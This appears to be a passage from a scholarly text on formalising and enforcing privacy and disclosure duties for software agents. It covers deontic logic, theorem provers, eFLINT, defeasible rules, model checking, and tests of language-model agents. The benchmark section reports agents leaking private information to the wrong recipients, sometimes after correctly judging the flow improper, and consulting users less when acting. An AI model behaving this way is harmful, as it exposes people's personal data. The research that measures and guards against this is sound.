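A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would reply that handing over one file to save five is correct. Even if that is right, the conclusion that prohibitions concern outcomes then comes from consequentialism and not from the attempt to program them. Wiegel's conclusion is also narrower than his own tools, which cover both acts and outcomes. When he introduces the logic, he notes that an act can be good whether or not its outcome is. His code for evaluating an act reports a match only if the type of the act and the type of its consequence both match.

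### Lying

The conclusion fits lying less well than it fits killing. Wiegel treats the two alike because nobody can simply lie in the way that one can simply raise a hand. A person lies by saying something in particular, such as "I did not steal the money". In Wiegel's account, the statement is a lie because it does not match what the speaker believes, but that belief is not an outcome of the statement.

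Suppose the laboratory has mixed up two samples, so Dr. Elby wrongly believes that Drostel has diabetes. To spare him the news, she tells him he is healthy. He ends up with a true belief, but she has lied to him, because lying is usually defined as stating something one believes to be false so that the hearer will believe it. If she had told him he was diabetic, she would have been honest and he would have believed something false. An agent that forbids any state in which the patient believes a falsehood would therefore prevent the honest mistake and allow the lie. The earlier ban on deception, ¬A → F[y STIT: B<sub>z</sub> A], has the same fault.

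A ban on lying has to mention the speaker's belief:

B<sub>y</sub> ¬A → F[y STIT: Told(y, z, A)]

Under this formula, if y believes that A is false, y may not bring it about that y has told z that A. The formula omits the intention to be believed, so it also prohibits y from saying something y believes is false as a joke. STIT represents an act by its result, so the formula replaces the act of telling with the state of having told. Any act can be rewritten as an outcome in this way, so if Wiegel's conclusion means only that, it is true but trivial.

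For a programmer, though, lying is easier to prevent than killing, because the agent can compare the outgoing message with its own belief set without predicting anything. If that belief set is open-world, the agent should send only statements it believes. Requiring only that it not believe the opposite would let it assert any statement it has no belief about.

A ban on lying would still allow true but misleading statements. A patient's agent could tell an insurer that the patient's lungs are healthy and omit the diseased liver, while believing everything it sends. To avoid misleading the insurer, the agent would have to predict what the insurer will infer.

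### Recognizing a breach

Even a well-placed prohibition is useless if the agent cannot tell which acts break it. Wiegel keeps general rules, such as the ban on lying, in one belief set and particular acts, such as saying "I'm a millionaire", in another. The agent has to work out whether the statement falls under the ban. It also has to know which acts to check. Hitting someone without cause is morally relevant and scratching one's ear is not, but the features that make an act relevant vary so much with the situation that nobody could list them all.

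Wiegel relieves the agent of this task. The designer restricts the agent to known types of acts and records each act's consequences, whom it affects, and how that person would evaluate the consequences. Wiegel compares the method to early speech recognition, which started in fields such as law and medicine, where words that are ambiguous elsewhere usually have only one meaning. He also considered training neural networks to recognize morally relevant acts, but expected very modest results from the technology of the time. He hoped that better technology would eventually let agents make these decisions while running.

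Fixed types work in the insurance program because its agents can only request, grant, deny and update labelled items of data. The method fails once people write freely. If an underwriter emails the marketing department, "I wouldn't sign Drostel up for the company marathon", she reveals something about his heart without sending any item labelled as medical.

### What language models recognize

A language model can read the underwriter's email and explain what it reveals, so it can attempt the classification and prediction that Wiegel's agents could not do. Researchers have tested this ability using contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information should fit the norms of its context.

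*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes conversations in which one language model holds private information and another tries to obtain it. The scenarios vary whether the current activity requires the information and whether the person asking is entitled to it. For example, after a purchase on an online marketplace, a buyer should give her address to the delivery team but not to the retailer's marketing team, even though the retailer does need the address. She also should not give it to another shopper who is chatting with her about laptops, even one who works for a courier firm.

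With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the holder always refused people who had no need and no relevant role, and always answered the rightful recipient. It leaked more often when the need was real but the recipient was wrong, as with the marketing team. In one conversation, a woman asks a supposed immigration officer to prove his identity. He replies that the portal where she could check it requires her social security number, and she eventually gives it to him. Wiegel's role-rights table guards against a similar mistake. The insurer needs the medical data to decide on the application, but the administrative employee who works on the application may not use the data.

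Other 2026 tests give an agent a task that requires sharing some of the information it finds and withholding the rest. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates office work, with four necessary and four sensitive items in each case. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses a personal workspace with a calendar, a messenger and four other applications. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven applications, including Gmail and Slack, and bases its forbidden disclosures on privacy laws.

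| Test | Systems tested | Cases | Cases with at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 9 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3 | 125 | 15.8% to 50.9% |
| Goel and Gurevych | 15 agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 117 | 13.7% to 98.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 12 agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 936 | 32.5% to 94.4% |

These rates do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other models leaked, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Almost all the agents that Guo and colleagues tested completed more than 95% of their tasks, so skill at the task did not prevent leaks. An agent with a low leak rate can also do its work poorly. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest breaches in the office test but passed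 on only about half of the information that the recipients needed.

In the test by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they should have withheld and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 17.1% of the credit card information. They seem much better at recognizing data that are sensitive almost anywhere than data that are unsuitable for one particular recipient. For example, when asked to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra included a record from the background check.

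Goel and Gurevych distinguish three kinds of error: sharing private items next to the relevant ones, sending everything when the request is vague, and ignoring who the recipient is. In one run, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send a colleague the remaining tasks. It sent all twelve, including those about the vet and the dry-cleaner.

One could object that the user had asked for exactly that. What counts as a leak is partly a matter of opinion, as *PrivacyAlign* (2026) states. It found that language models used as judges agreed with one another more often after seeing how people had rated other responses to the same scenario. To avoid disputed cases, Guo and colleagues had a model answer as three kinds of people, from very strict about privacy to unconcerned, and kept only disclosures that all three considered wrong.

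*Position* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, arguing that many tests presented as applying contextual integrity measure only whether "sensitive" data was disclosed. Such a test would reward an agent for withholding a diagnosis from the patient's own physician.

### Judging correctly and acting accordingly

An agent may leak because it does not recognize a breach, or because it recognizes the breach and commits it anyway. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, separated the two using 493 cases. When asked whether the private information in these cases was sensitive, a model, apparently GPT-4o, classified it as sensitive 98.0% of the time. When the same model had to write the message, it leaked in 33.1% of cases, despite an instruction to be discreet. A model that classified everything as sensitive would score 100%, so the 98.0% is weak evidence that the model can tell sensitive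 information from other information. But it does show that few of the leaks happened because the model failed to recognize sensitive information.

The model's written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and dealt only with completing the task, which may explain the leaks. The researchers therefore made the model list every information flow before writing, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and conditions, and judge each one. GPT-4o's leak rate fell to 8.3%. This checking step resembles a context condition because the model has to check for a breach before it acts. Unlike in JACK, however, the model can ignore the result.

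Wang, Yu and colleagues examined the 36 leaks that remained when DeepSeek-R1 used this method. In 18 the model had wrongly judged the flow acceptable, in 3 it had overlooked the flow, and in 11 it had judged correctly but leaked anyway. The other 4 had different causes, such as scoring errors. Once the model had to judge explicitly, it thus failed to recognize an unacceptable flow about twice as often as it failed to act on a correct judgment.

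Similar gaps appear elsewhere. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gave agents 100 cases and asked whether a proposed action was permitted in each. When given all the evidence, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in only 28% to 52% of the same cases, though some of that drop must come from the extra work. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model asked the user for guidance less often when acting than when judging the same 48 scenarios. That would be a serious fault in Dr. Elby's agent, which should ask Drostel before it corrects his questionnaire.

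Some researchers have looked inside models for the gap between recognizing a violation and avoiding it. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, studied four small open models. They could tell appropriate flows of information from inappropriate ones using a model's internal activity, with a score of up to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet one model, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays, only half of which called for secrecy. Changing its internal activity along the directions for information type, recipient and conditions of sharing reduced this rate to 5%. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) likewise found that the information behind a safety judgment is still present when a model chooses an action, but that partly different internal structures control the choice.

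Developers can reduce the gap without such access. When Goel and Gurevych had three agents name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and the agents included the required information more often. Using a separate model to edit each message before it was sent also reduced leaks. However, the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63% to 23%, because that model had no information about the task. An insurer that adds a check on outgoing messages therefore has to give the checker the purpose of each message.

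*Privacy Conductor* (2026) treats models' failures to respect such instructions as a reason to move enforcement outside the model. An insurer could have a language model label each document and a fixed program decide from the label who may receive it. The set of labels would be fixed in advance, like Wiegel's types, except that a model would assign them. The program would always enforce a correct label, but it would also mishandle a mislabeled document every time. It could keep Drostel's file from the marketing department, but it could not stop an underwriter who is allowed to read the file from writing the email about the marathon.

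## Running the rules with theorem provers, norm languages or runtime checks

A program that decides who may receive a document needs rules it can execute. The Delft plans are executable but only imitate the logic, while other methods let a program draw consequences from the rules themselves. Two rules are enough to compare these methods: a physician must tell her patient his diagnosis, and she may not tell anyone else without his consent.

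### Asking a theorem prover

A theorem prover searches for a proof that a conclusion follows from given premises. The most powerful provers work in classical logic, which has no symbol for obligation. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method that defines such a symbol within classical higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties as well as things.

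Let I stand for "Dr. Elby informs Drostel of his diabetes". LogiKEy treats I as a function that is true in some possible situations, or worlds, and false in others. R(w, v) means that v is an ideal alternative to w. Obligation is then a definition:

(O I)(w) = for every v, if R(w, v) then I(v)

The usual account of obligation can be written in a form that an existing classical prover can use. Adding the condition that every world has at least one ideal alternative gives standard deontic logic. System E, a more elaborate logic, takes only about thirty lines to encode.

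Users type their rules into a proof assistant called Isabelle. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) explains two of its commands. Sledgehammer looks for a proof, and Nitpick looks for a model, a small imaginary situation in which all the premises are true. Nitpick can also look for a countermodel, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

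In Wiegel's wording, the ban on disclosure also covers the patient himself, so without his consent the two rules give both O I and O¬I. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so Sledgehammer should find a proof of a contradiction, and Nitpick should find no model. If the programmer excludes the patient from the ban, Nitpick can find a model with one world, in which Dr. Elby informs Drostel and nobody else.

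Benzmüller and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 on rules from European data protection law. Companies must process personal data lawfully and erase any data they have processed unlawfully. A contract adds that they must keep lawfully processed data. When the researchers supposed that a company had processed somebody's data unlawfully, it followed in standard deontic logic that the company must both erase the data and keep them. A prover found the contradiction within milliseconds. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the provers also proved an obligation to kill Mary, one of the people named in the file. Trying to prove an absurd conclusion is thus an easy way to find out that the rules contradict each other.

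### Choosing the formula and the logic

The result depends on how the user writes a conditional rule. Let C stand for "Drostel has consented". Wiegel's form of the ban, applied to Drostel as the recipient, is ¬C → O¬I, meaning that if he has not consented, Dr. Elby must not inform him. The user could instead put the whole condition inside the obligation, as O(¬C → ¬I). This avoids the contradiction, but together with O I it has the unintended consequence O C, that Drostel ought to consent.

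Logicians know this difficulty from a puzzle by Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Benzmüller and colleagues had their students test the four standard ways of expressing these sentences in logic. One is contradictory. In each of the other three, at least one of the sentences follows from another, although they are independent in English.

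Such failures have led logicians to write conditional duties with a special operator, O(A/B), which means "A is obligatory given B". System E ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(A/B) is true if A holds in all the best worlds where B holds. With this logic, Nitpick found a model of the data protection rules and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

For the physician's rules, the change is less helpful. Let D stand for "Drostel has diabetes". The duty becomes O(I/D) and the faulty ban becomes O(¬I/¬C), and the contradiction disappears. But suppose Drostel has diabetes and has not consented. The best worlds in which he has diabetes may all be worlds in which he consents, so the duty does not settle this case. The ban does not settle it either, and Nitpick could find a countermodel to each answer. A programmer who tested only for contradictions would miss the mistake in the ban that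 standard deontic logic had exposed.

System E even allows directly conflicting obligations, such as O(I/D) and O(¬I/D), to both be true. Its definition does not guarantee that there is a best world, and if there is none, every obligation is vacuously true. Users can prevent this by requiring a best world whenever the condition is possible, but they have to know about the problem. Benzmüller and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of logic to the user because they expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to remain open for a long time.

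### What a prover costs

Higher-order logic is undecidable, which means that no procedure can settle every question in it. The basic version of system E is decidable, but it cannot express rules about "every patient" or "every outsider", as the physician's rules require. In practice, a search that finds nothing stops at a time limit, which the data protection files set at 20 seconds. When the researchers used provers to look for a contradiction in system E, the provers timed out, which left open whether one existed. The model that Nitpick found showed that the rules were consistent.

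Reasoning about action is harder still. When a master's student, Paul Meder, added a version of the STIT operator to LogiKEy, the model finder Nitpick stopped responding. His logic requires infinitely many worlds, while Nitpick searches only finite models. The example above avoids the problem by treating "Dr. Elby informs Drostel" as one unanalysed sentence. Splitting it into STIT and K would also bring back the proof that the patient ought to be ill.

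In three years of teaching with Isabelle, Benzmüller and colleagues saw recurring problems with its syntax, its installation and the gap between finding a proof and understanding it. They now turn countermodels into diagrams that a lawyer or physician could discuss without reading code.

### Norms as running code

A prover works out what follows from a fixed set of premises. An insurer also has to keep track of duties that begin and end as people act. The language eFLINT does this, and van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) describe it in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*. An eFLINT program stores the facts that are true at present, and each act adds or removes some of them. In simplified notation, the physician's rules might look like this:

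```
act GiveConsent
    actor: patient          recipient: physician
    creates: Consent

act TellOutsider
    actor: physician        recipient: outsider
    condition: Consent

event NewDiagnosis
    creates: DutyToInform

duty DutyToInform
    holder: physician       claimant: patient

act InformPatient
    actor: physician        recipient: patient
    terminates: DutyToInform
```

When the laboratory reports Drostel's diabetes, the program creates a duty for Dr. Elby to inform him. Drostel is the claimant, the person who can demand that she fulfill the duty. The program stores the duty until she informs him, so an auditor can print a list of unfulfilled duties, which the Delft program could not provide.

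eFLINT separates what people can do from what they are permitted to do. If Dr. Elby tells the marketing department without consent, eFLINT registers a violation but also records that the department now has the information. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that no system can prevent every violation by design, because people interpret rules differently, rules conflict, and some duties require acts, such as making a phone call, that software cannot force anyone to perform.

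Giving consent is a power in Hohfeld's sense, and eFLINT represents powers as acts that create or remove permissions and duties. According to *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT*, a 2024 study of the language in public administration, a user who follows these changes step by step can see exactly where a violation occurs.

The language also has rules for deriving one fact from another. Just as a rule can state that every car is a vehicle, a programmer could write that an insulin prescription counts as information about diabetes. The program would then protect the prescription too, without a separate entry for each patient, though somebody still has to think of the rule. Van Binsbergen and colleagues leave it to people to decide which legal category a real situation falls into, and point out that such decisions can end up in court.

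The same specification can be used to test a design, monitor the running system and audit its records. Eleven software systems have used eFLINT, including a service that an industrial partner operates. Lawyers are meant to fill in forms in a related language, FLINT, with fields for the actor, object and result of each act, while software experts write the eFLINT code.

Similar languages have narrower purposes, such as Symboleo for contracts and Catala for calculating things like taxes. The choice of language may matter less than the designers of these languages suggest. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) uses eFLINT to combine data protection law with agreements between organizations, but acknowledges that other logic-based languages could have represented the same norms.

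However, eFLINT has no built-in way to represent what a person can infer, so a programmer has to write a rule for every revealing combination of files, such as the two halves of the website log.

### Rules with exceptions

Excluding the patient from the ban meant rewriting it, and every further exception would make it longer. Defeasible rules avoid this because, as with Horty's defaults, a ranking determines which rule gives way:

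r<sub>1</sub>: if the patient has not consented, the physician must not tell z

r<sub>2</sub>: if z is the patient, the physician must tell z

r<sub>3</sub>: if a court demands the information for z, the physician must tell z

r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub> both outrank r<sub>1</sub>.

The program finds a rule whose condition is true and checks whether any rule with the opposite conclusion also applies. It accepts the first rule's conclusion only if an applicable rule outranks each opposing rule that applies. When z is Drostel, r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> both apply and r<sub>2</sub> outranks r<sub>1</sub>, so Dr. Elby must tell him. When z is the marketing department, only r<sub>1</sub> applies, so the ban holds. If a court order arrives, the program withdraws the ban for the court. Classical logic could not do this, because new facts never cancel its earlier conclusions.

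The program can also output the rules that applied and the one that prevailed, as an explanation of its result. When two opposing rules apply and neither outranks the other, as with truth and privacy in the false questionnaire case, it reaches no conclusion.

One of Wiegel's reasons for preferring modal logic, that it had better methods for deciding questions mechanically, is weak for rules like these. Michael Maher showed in 2001 that the conclusions of defeasible rules without variables can be computed in time proportional to the size of the rule set. An insurer can remove the variables by writing out each rule for every person and item of data, although this produces a very long list.

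### Policies about what people know

Some privacy rules concern what a person knows, however they learned it. *Model Checking Social Network Models* (Pardo and Schneider, 2017) develops policies of this kind for social networks, such as "Only my friends can know my location". Its model gives each user a knowledge base containing what they have learned. A user knows a statement if it follows logically from their knowledge base.

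In their example, Alice has read Bob's post saying that he is in a pub. Her knowledge base also contains the rule that whoever posts from a pub is there, so she knows Bob's location even though nobody sent it to her as a location. The physician's ban works the same way. If an outsider learns that Drostel takes insulin, and the knowledge base contains a rule connecting insulin with diabetes, the program finds that the outsider knows D and that the policy is broken.

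The usual method represents a person's knowledge by all the worlds the person considers possible. Pardo and Schneider proved that checking separate knowledge bases is decidable and takes less computation than this, which matters for a network with millions of users. The software they built for this paper is a proof of concept that checks whether a formula holds in a given model of a network. To protect a post, a network would have to run the check on the state the post would produce and then do any blocking itself.

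To keep each knowledge base consistent, the program does not add anything that contradicts what is already there. This is a weakness, because if an outsider first hears a false rumour that Drostel is healthy and later learns of his diabetes, the model cannot store the truth and the policy appears intact. The network also records only what people learn through it, so if an insurance employee hears the diagnosis over lunch, the program's knowledge base for that employee does not include it.

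A person may also know less than the logic implies. In *Privacy by Design*, Antignac and Le Métayer (2014) object that standard epistemic logic treats everyone as knowing all the consequences of what they know. Someone who received a hash of a diagnosis, a scrambled version made to conceal it, would count as knowing the diagnosis. Antignac and Le Métayer therefore add a second operator for the knowledge an agent can compute, with separate inference rules for each agent. This lets a designer recognize that concealment can protect the data.

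The Delft logic also leaves out time, which later work has begun to add. *Timed Epistemic Knowledge Bases for Social Networks (Extended Version)* (Pardo, Sánchez and Schneider, 2017) attaches times to facts and to knowledge, so a policy can depend on when somebody learned something. A rule that Drostel's consent ends in December needs such dates.

### Between a language model and its tools

A rule protects people only if a program checks it before sending a message. In the design that Benzmüller and colleagues proposed in 2019, one component suggests an action, and a separate "ethical reasoner" checks it against the rules before anything happens. The first component can work in any way, so it could be a language model. The systems built with eFLINT have a similar component, which other software can query at runtime.

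Suppose Dr. Elby uses an assistant built on a language model, and it is about to send Drostel's diagnosis to the marketing department:

1. The model requests the email tool and supplies the recipient and the text.
2. A small program intercepts the request and describes it in the vocabulary of the rules, as a physician telling an outsider a diagnosis.
3. The rule engine looks for Drostel's consent and finds none.
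4. The program blocks the email and either returns the reason to the model or asks Dr. Elby.

The model cannot override the check, but the second step is a weak point. Ordinary code can describe a labelled medical record. A sentence like the one about the company marathon needs another model to infer what it reveals, and that model may be wrong.

Such a check also suits the ban much better than the duty. An assistant that never tells Drostel about his diabetes makes no request for the check to intercept. To enforce the duty, the rule engine has to store it, track the time and remind the assistant or Dr. Elby. An eFLINT duty gives the engine an entry to monitor, but a filter on outgoing messages has no such entry.

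The choice of engine may depend on speed. Benzmüller and colleagues take their data protection example to show that a machine can reason about violations while a system runs, but the example has only two people and two items of data. A prover finds an existing prohibition quickly. An act is permitted if no prohibition follows, however, so the prover may spend the full 20 seconds searching for one. If time runs out, the cautious response is to block the message, and the patient may have to wait for information he is entitled to.

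Most organizations already have simpler file access checks. Languages such as XACML let an administrator change the access rules without changing the rest of the software. But as van Binsbergen and colleagues note, XACML does not directly represent obligations or powers. For example, an administrator can use it to deny the marketing department access to a file, but not to record Dr. Elby's obligation to telephone Drostel.

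### Letting a model write the formulas

Writing rules for any of these systems takes skill, and language models can now draft them. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested this in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* on 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a feverish and confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion is that he ought to be treated.

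The language model translates the premises, the explanation and the conclusion into formulas. LogiKEy checks their syntax and consistency, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues compared GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, each with four logics.

GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, reaching a proof in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67%). First-order logic, which has no operator for obligation, produced fewer syntax errors but also fewer proofs, and took longest. It did best on everyday reasoning, while the logics with an obligation operator did better on ethics. The two logics of conditional duty caused more syntax errors, especially in the bioethical cases. Both models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

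A proof shows that the formulas support the conclusion, even if they misstate the original argument, so the 77.67% does not measure how accurately the model translated the text. The model may also add missing premises. For the feverish patient, GPT-4o proposed a new premise that one ought to treat when the benefit of saving a life is the main consideration and the reason against treatment has lost its force, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A model that repaired the physician's rules in this way could make a proof succeed by inventing a duty or an exception.

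A prover can still catch some bad translations if a person asks the right questions. Wiegel's ban swapped the physician and the patient. If a language model repeated the mistake, the user could ask whether Dr. Elby is forbidden to tell the marketing department about Drostel, and Nitpick would find a countermodel. Benzmüller and colleagues use language models this way in class, where the prover tests the draft and the students judge whether it captures the intended meaning.

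### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can derive | What explanation it offers | What it enforces | How far it scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiKEy | consequences and contradictions | a proof or a countermodel | nothing by itself | small examples in milliseconds, but searches can time out |
| eFLINT | current duties, permissions and violations | the act and the condition it broke | whatever the surrounding software blocks | eleven systems, one of them in operation |
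| Defeasible rules | duties once exceptions are taken into account | the rules that applied and their ranking | whatever the surrounding software blocks | large sets of rules without variables |
| Pardo and Schneider's policies | what each user can infer | the stored facts behind the inference | nothing until a network acts on the result | cheaper than checking possible worlds, but only a proof of concept |
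| Check on a model's tools | whatever its rule engine derives | the rule behind a refusal | bans on acts that pass through it | as far as the engine and the descriptions of acts allow |

An insurer could combine these approaches. It could use a prover while drafting the rules, when a 20-second wait is harmless and contradictions are still easy to fix. For daily operation, eFLINT suits duties that somebody must follow up, and defeasible rules suit a policy with many exceptions. Knowledge bases are worth the extra work where individually harmless items reveal a secret when combined, as with anonymized records and the list that links them to names.

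## Testing whether the agents respect the rules

However an insurer runs its rules, someone has to check that the finished agents obey them. Wiegel lists five situations in which an insurance application can go wrong, which he presents as conflicts and mistakes. Each can be turned into a test by adding a starting state, a trigger and the result that the rules require.

### Five tests for the insurance case

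| Situation | Starting state | Trigger | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question outside consent | Drostel's consent covers his heart only | The insurer asks about his heart and liver | The insurer learns nothing about his liver |
| False statement noticed | The questionnaire denies that he smoked, but Dr. Elby's file shows that he did | Dr. Elby reads the questionnaire | She asserts nothing she believes false; the rest depends on how her duties rank |
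| Data sold | An underwriter may read questionnaires to assess applications | A pharmaceutical firm offers to buy them | The firm receives nothing |
| Wrong envelope | The administrative employee has no medical data | A questionnaire arrives on her desk | She neither uses it nor passes on its contents |
| Marketing request | The insurer holds records with policyholders' names | Marketers ask for them for policy-making | They receive anonymized data at most |

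Writing down the required results exposes gaps in the rules. The fourth test can pass even if the employee does not forward the questionnaire, because the role-rights table gives her no duty to do so. An insurer that considers this a failure must add that duty before testing for it. The fifth test involves marketers, who have no row in the table, so its result depends on how the program handles an unknown role.

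The program relies on the purpose the underwriter states, so the sale needs two versions, one in which he admits why he wants the questionnaires and one in which he lies about it.

An agent that refuses every request would pass the first, third and fifth tests, so each needs a matching test in which the agent has to release something, such as an answer about Drostel's heart or a questionnaire for an honest underwriter.

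### What the Delft runs showed

Wiegel's program was small, with ten types of plan and seven types of event. Two of the event types seem to have served only to start experiments, one by triggering a request for information and the other a change in data.

In his view, the runs confirm that DEAL can be implemented. To his surprise, the individual plans were simple, with context conditions of only one to four variables. The hard part was how plans and events triggered one another. After he added several agents, the number of potential relationships "soon became daunting", and he struggled to keep track of them even with JACK's development tools. Keeping the settings for plans and events in configuration files helped, because he could change an experiment without rebuilding the program. Once the basic mechanisms worked, adding another agent was fairly easy.

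These findings are mainly about the effort of programming the agents. Wiegel's chapter gives no outcome for any of the five situations. It also has no count of requests that the agents wrongly granted or refused, no comparison with a simpler design such as an ordinary access list, and no public code. The runs are therefore not evidence that the agents kept medical data from the wrong people.

His finding about complexity also affects how to test such a program. ProtectPrivacy and ObligationToInform can each work perfectly alone, but problems arise when the same change in data triggers both. A tester who examines the plans one at a time will miss these problems.

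### Could anyone repeat the experiment?

Elsewhere in the thesis, Wiegel sets standards for experiments in philosophy. Other researchers should be able to repeat the experiments. Where that would take too many resources, the experimenter should keep a protocol of every step so that outsiders can check the work. The experimenter should also publish all assumptions and settings with the findings, and let others watch the experiment.

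The easiest way to repeat an experiment is to run one's own program again. Wiegel thinks every experimenter should aim for a harder kind of repetition, which replaces the conceptual framework. For his own work, that would mean replacing the BDI model with something like game theory and checking whether the results hold. He knew of no case in which other researchers had repeated an experiment of this sort.

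He concedes that most research in the field, including his own, falls short of these standards. One of the propositions he defended with the thesis calls for international standards of this kind. To repeat the insurance experiment exactly, a researcher would need both his code and his configuration files, which contained settings for the plans and actions.

### Chinese walls and isographs

Wiegel proposed two aids for tracking who knew what. The first, the moral Chinese wall, is named after the barrier between departments of a bank that must not share information. Wiegel's walls separate spheres, and each agent's role determines its sphere. If information turns up with an agent on the wrong side of a wall, the rights, duties or spheres are not working as intended. The second aid, the deontic isograph, is a group of agents who have the same rights to an item of information and the same knowledge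 of it. Plotting the group on a map of the organization shows how far the item has spread.

In his example, the personal details of a Mrs. Jones may move between a medical sphere and an application sphere but must not reach a policy-making sphere.

The insurance case divides the spheres differently, with the underwriter and the administrative employee sharing one sphere, the decision on the application. The choice of spheres affects whether the wall can detect the misdirected envelope. If the medical department has its own sphere, the questionnaire has wrongly crossed a boundary, but if the two employees share a sphere, there is no boundary between them and the check finds nothing wrong. Separate spheres also need separate walls for each data item, because Mrs. Jones's address may pass between the two departments but her medical history may not.

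Besides pointing to a leak when someone knows a fact without having a right to it, the map could point to an unfulfilled duty to inform when someone has a right to be told a fact but does not know it. The second failure is hard to spot in a message log, which has no entry for a message that nobody sent.

Wiegel writes that he developed and applied these ideas during the implementation, but in a footnote he describes the map as a conceptual prototype that was not yet part of the experimental software. The program therefore could not yet raise an alarm by itself.

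### A leak that no message contains

Walls and message logs both miss what people work out for themselves. Suppose the underwriter tells the administrative employee only that Drostel must pay 75% more than the standard premium. The employee also has a list of surcharges, which she needs to calculate premiums, and diabetes is the only condition on it with a 75% surcharge. Let r stand for the employee, S for "Drostel pays the 75% surcharge" and D for "Drostel has diabetes".

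1. K<sub>r</sub> S. The underwriter has told her about the surcharge.
2. K<sub>r</sub>(S → D). She knows from the list that if he pays it, he has diabetes.
3. K<sub>r</sub> D. She therefore knows that he has diabetes.

She needed both items for her work, and neither had a medical label. To find the leak, a test must calculate what follows from the facts in her belief set, as Pardo and Schneider do for users of social networks. The designer can save computing time by giving the reasoning engine weaker axioms, as *Formalising Privacy Policies in Social Networks* suggests, but the engine may then miss conclusions that a clever employee would draw.

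Such an engine also detects only what follows with certainty. Suppose the 75% surcharge also applied to a second, rarer disease, and nine out of ten customers who paid it had diabetes. Line 2 would no longer hold, so the test would find no leak, even though the employee could be fairly confident of the diagnosis. Markovich and colleagues point out that people can use the patterns machine learning finds in data to infer information that someone may not want to share.

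### Checking every reachable state

Some failures depend on timing. Suppose Drostel has consented to a question about his heart but may withdraw his consent at any moment. An ordinary test, in which the insurer asks, the agent checks for consent and the agent answers, finds no fault. If Drostel withdraws before the check, the agent correctly refuses. But there is another possible order:

1. The insurer asks about Drostel's heart.
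2. The agent finds valid consent and starts its plan for answering.
3. Drostel withdraws his consent.
4. The agent sends the answer.

The agent tested the context condition before the plan started, so the withdrawal came too late to stop it. A tester might never think of this order. Even six events with no fixed order can happen in 720 different sequences.

Model checking can find violations that a tester might not think to test for. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state and generates every state that a single event could lead to. It then does the same from each new state until it finds no new ones. If the system can violate the required property, the checker outputs a sequence of events that leads to the violation.

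In this example, the agent may be waiting, considering the question, about to answer, finished answering or finished refusing, and Drostel's consent may be valid or withdrawn. That makes ten combinations, all of which can occur except a refusal while the consent is valid. When the programmer uses the checker to test whether the agent ever sends an answer after a withdrawal, it returns the four steps above. The programmer can then make the agent recheck the consent at the moment of sending.

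A theorem prover searches for a proof, whereas a model checker tests a property against all possible executions of a model, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains. The model may differ from the program, as Wiegel's formulas differ from his plans. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an alternative that explores the executions of the program itself. A tool called AJPF does this for BDI agents. According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), the framework it belongs to can handle many BDI languages, provided they have a Java-based interpreter. JACK agents would probably need to be rewritten in one of these languages before AJPF could check them.

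### An aircraft that has to break a rule

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* to show that an agent chooses, to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical plan available. Their earlier paper on the same work, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes in detail a prototype that controls an unmanned aircraft.

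The agent normally follows plans that obey the Rules of the Air. When no such plan is left, a separate planner suggests new ones and lists the ethical concerns each might violate. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious, and if two plans tie, it compares their other violations.

In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a turn to the right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then suggests three plans, where a higher rank means a more serious violation:

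| Plan | Concerns it may violate, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | avoiding collisions with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | staying above 500 feet (2), avoiding objects on the ground (3), avoiding collisions with aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left and, if that fails too, returns to base.

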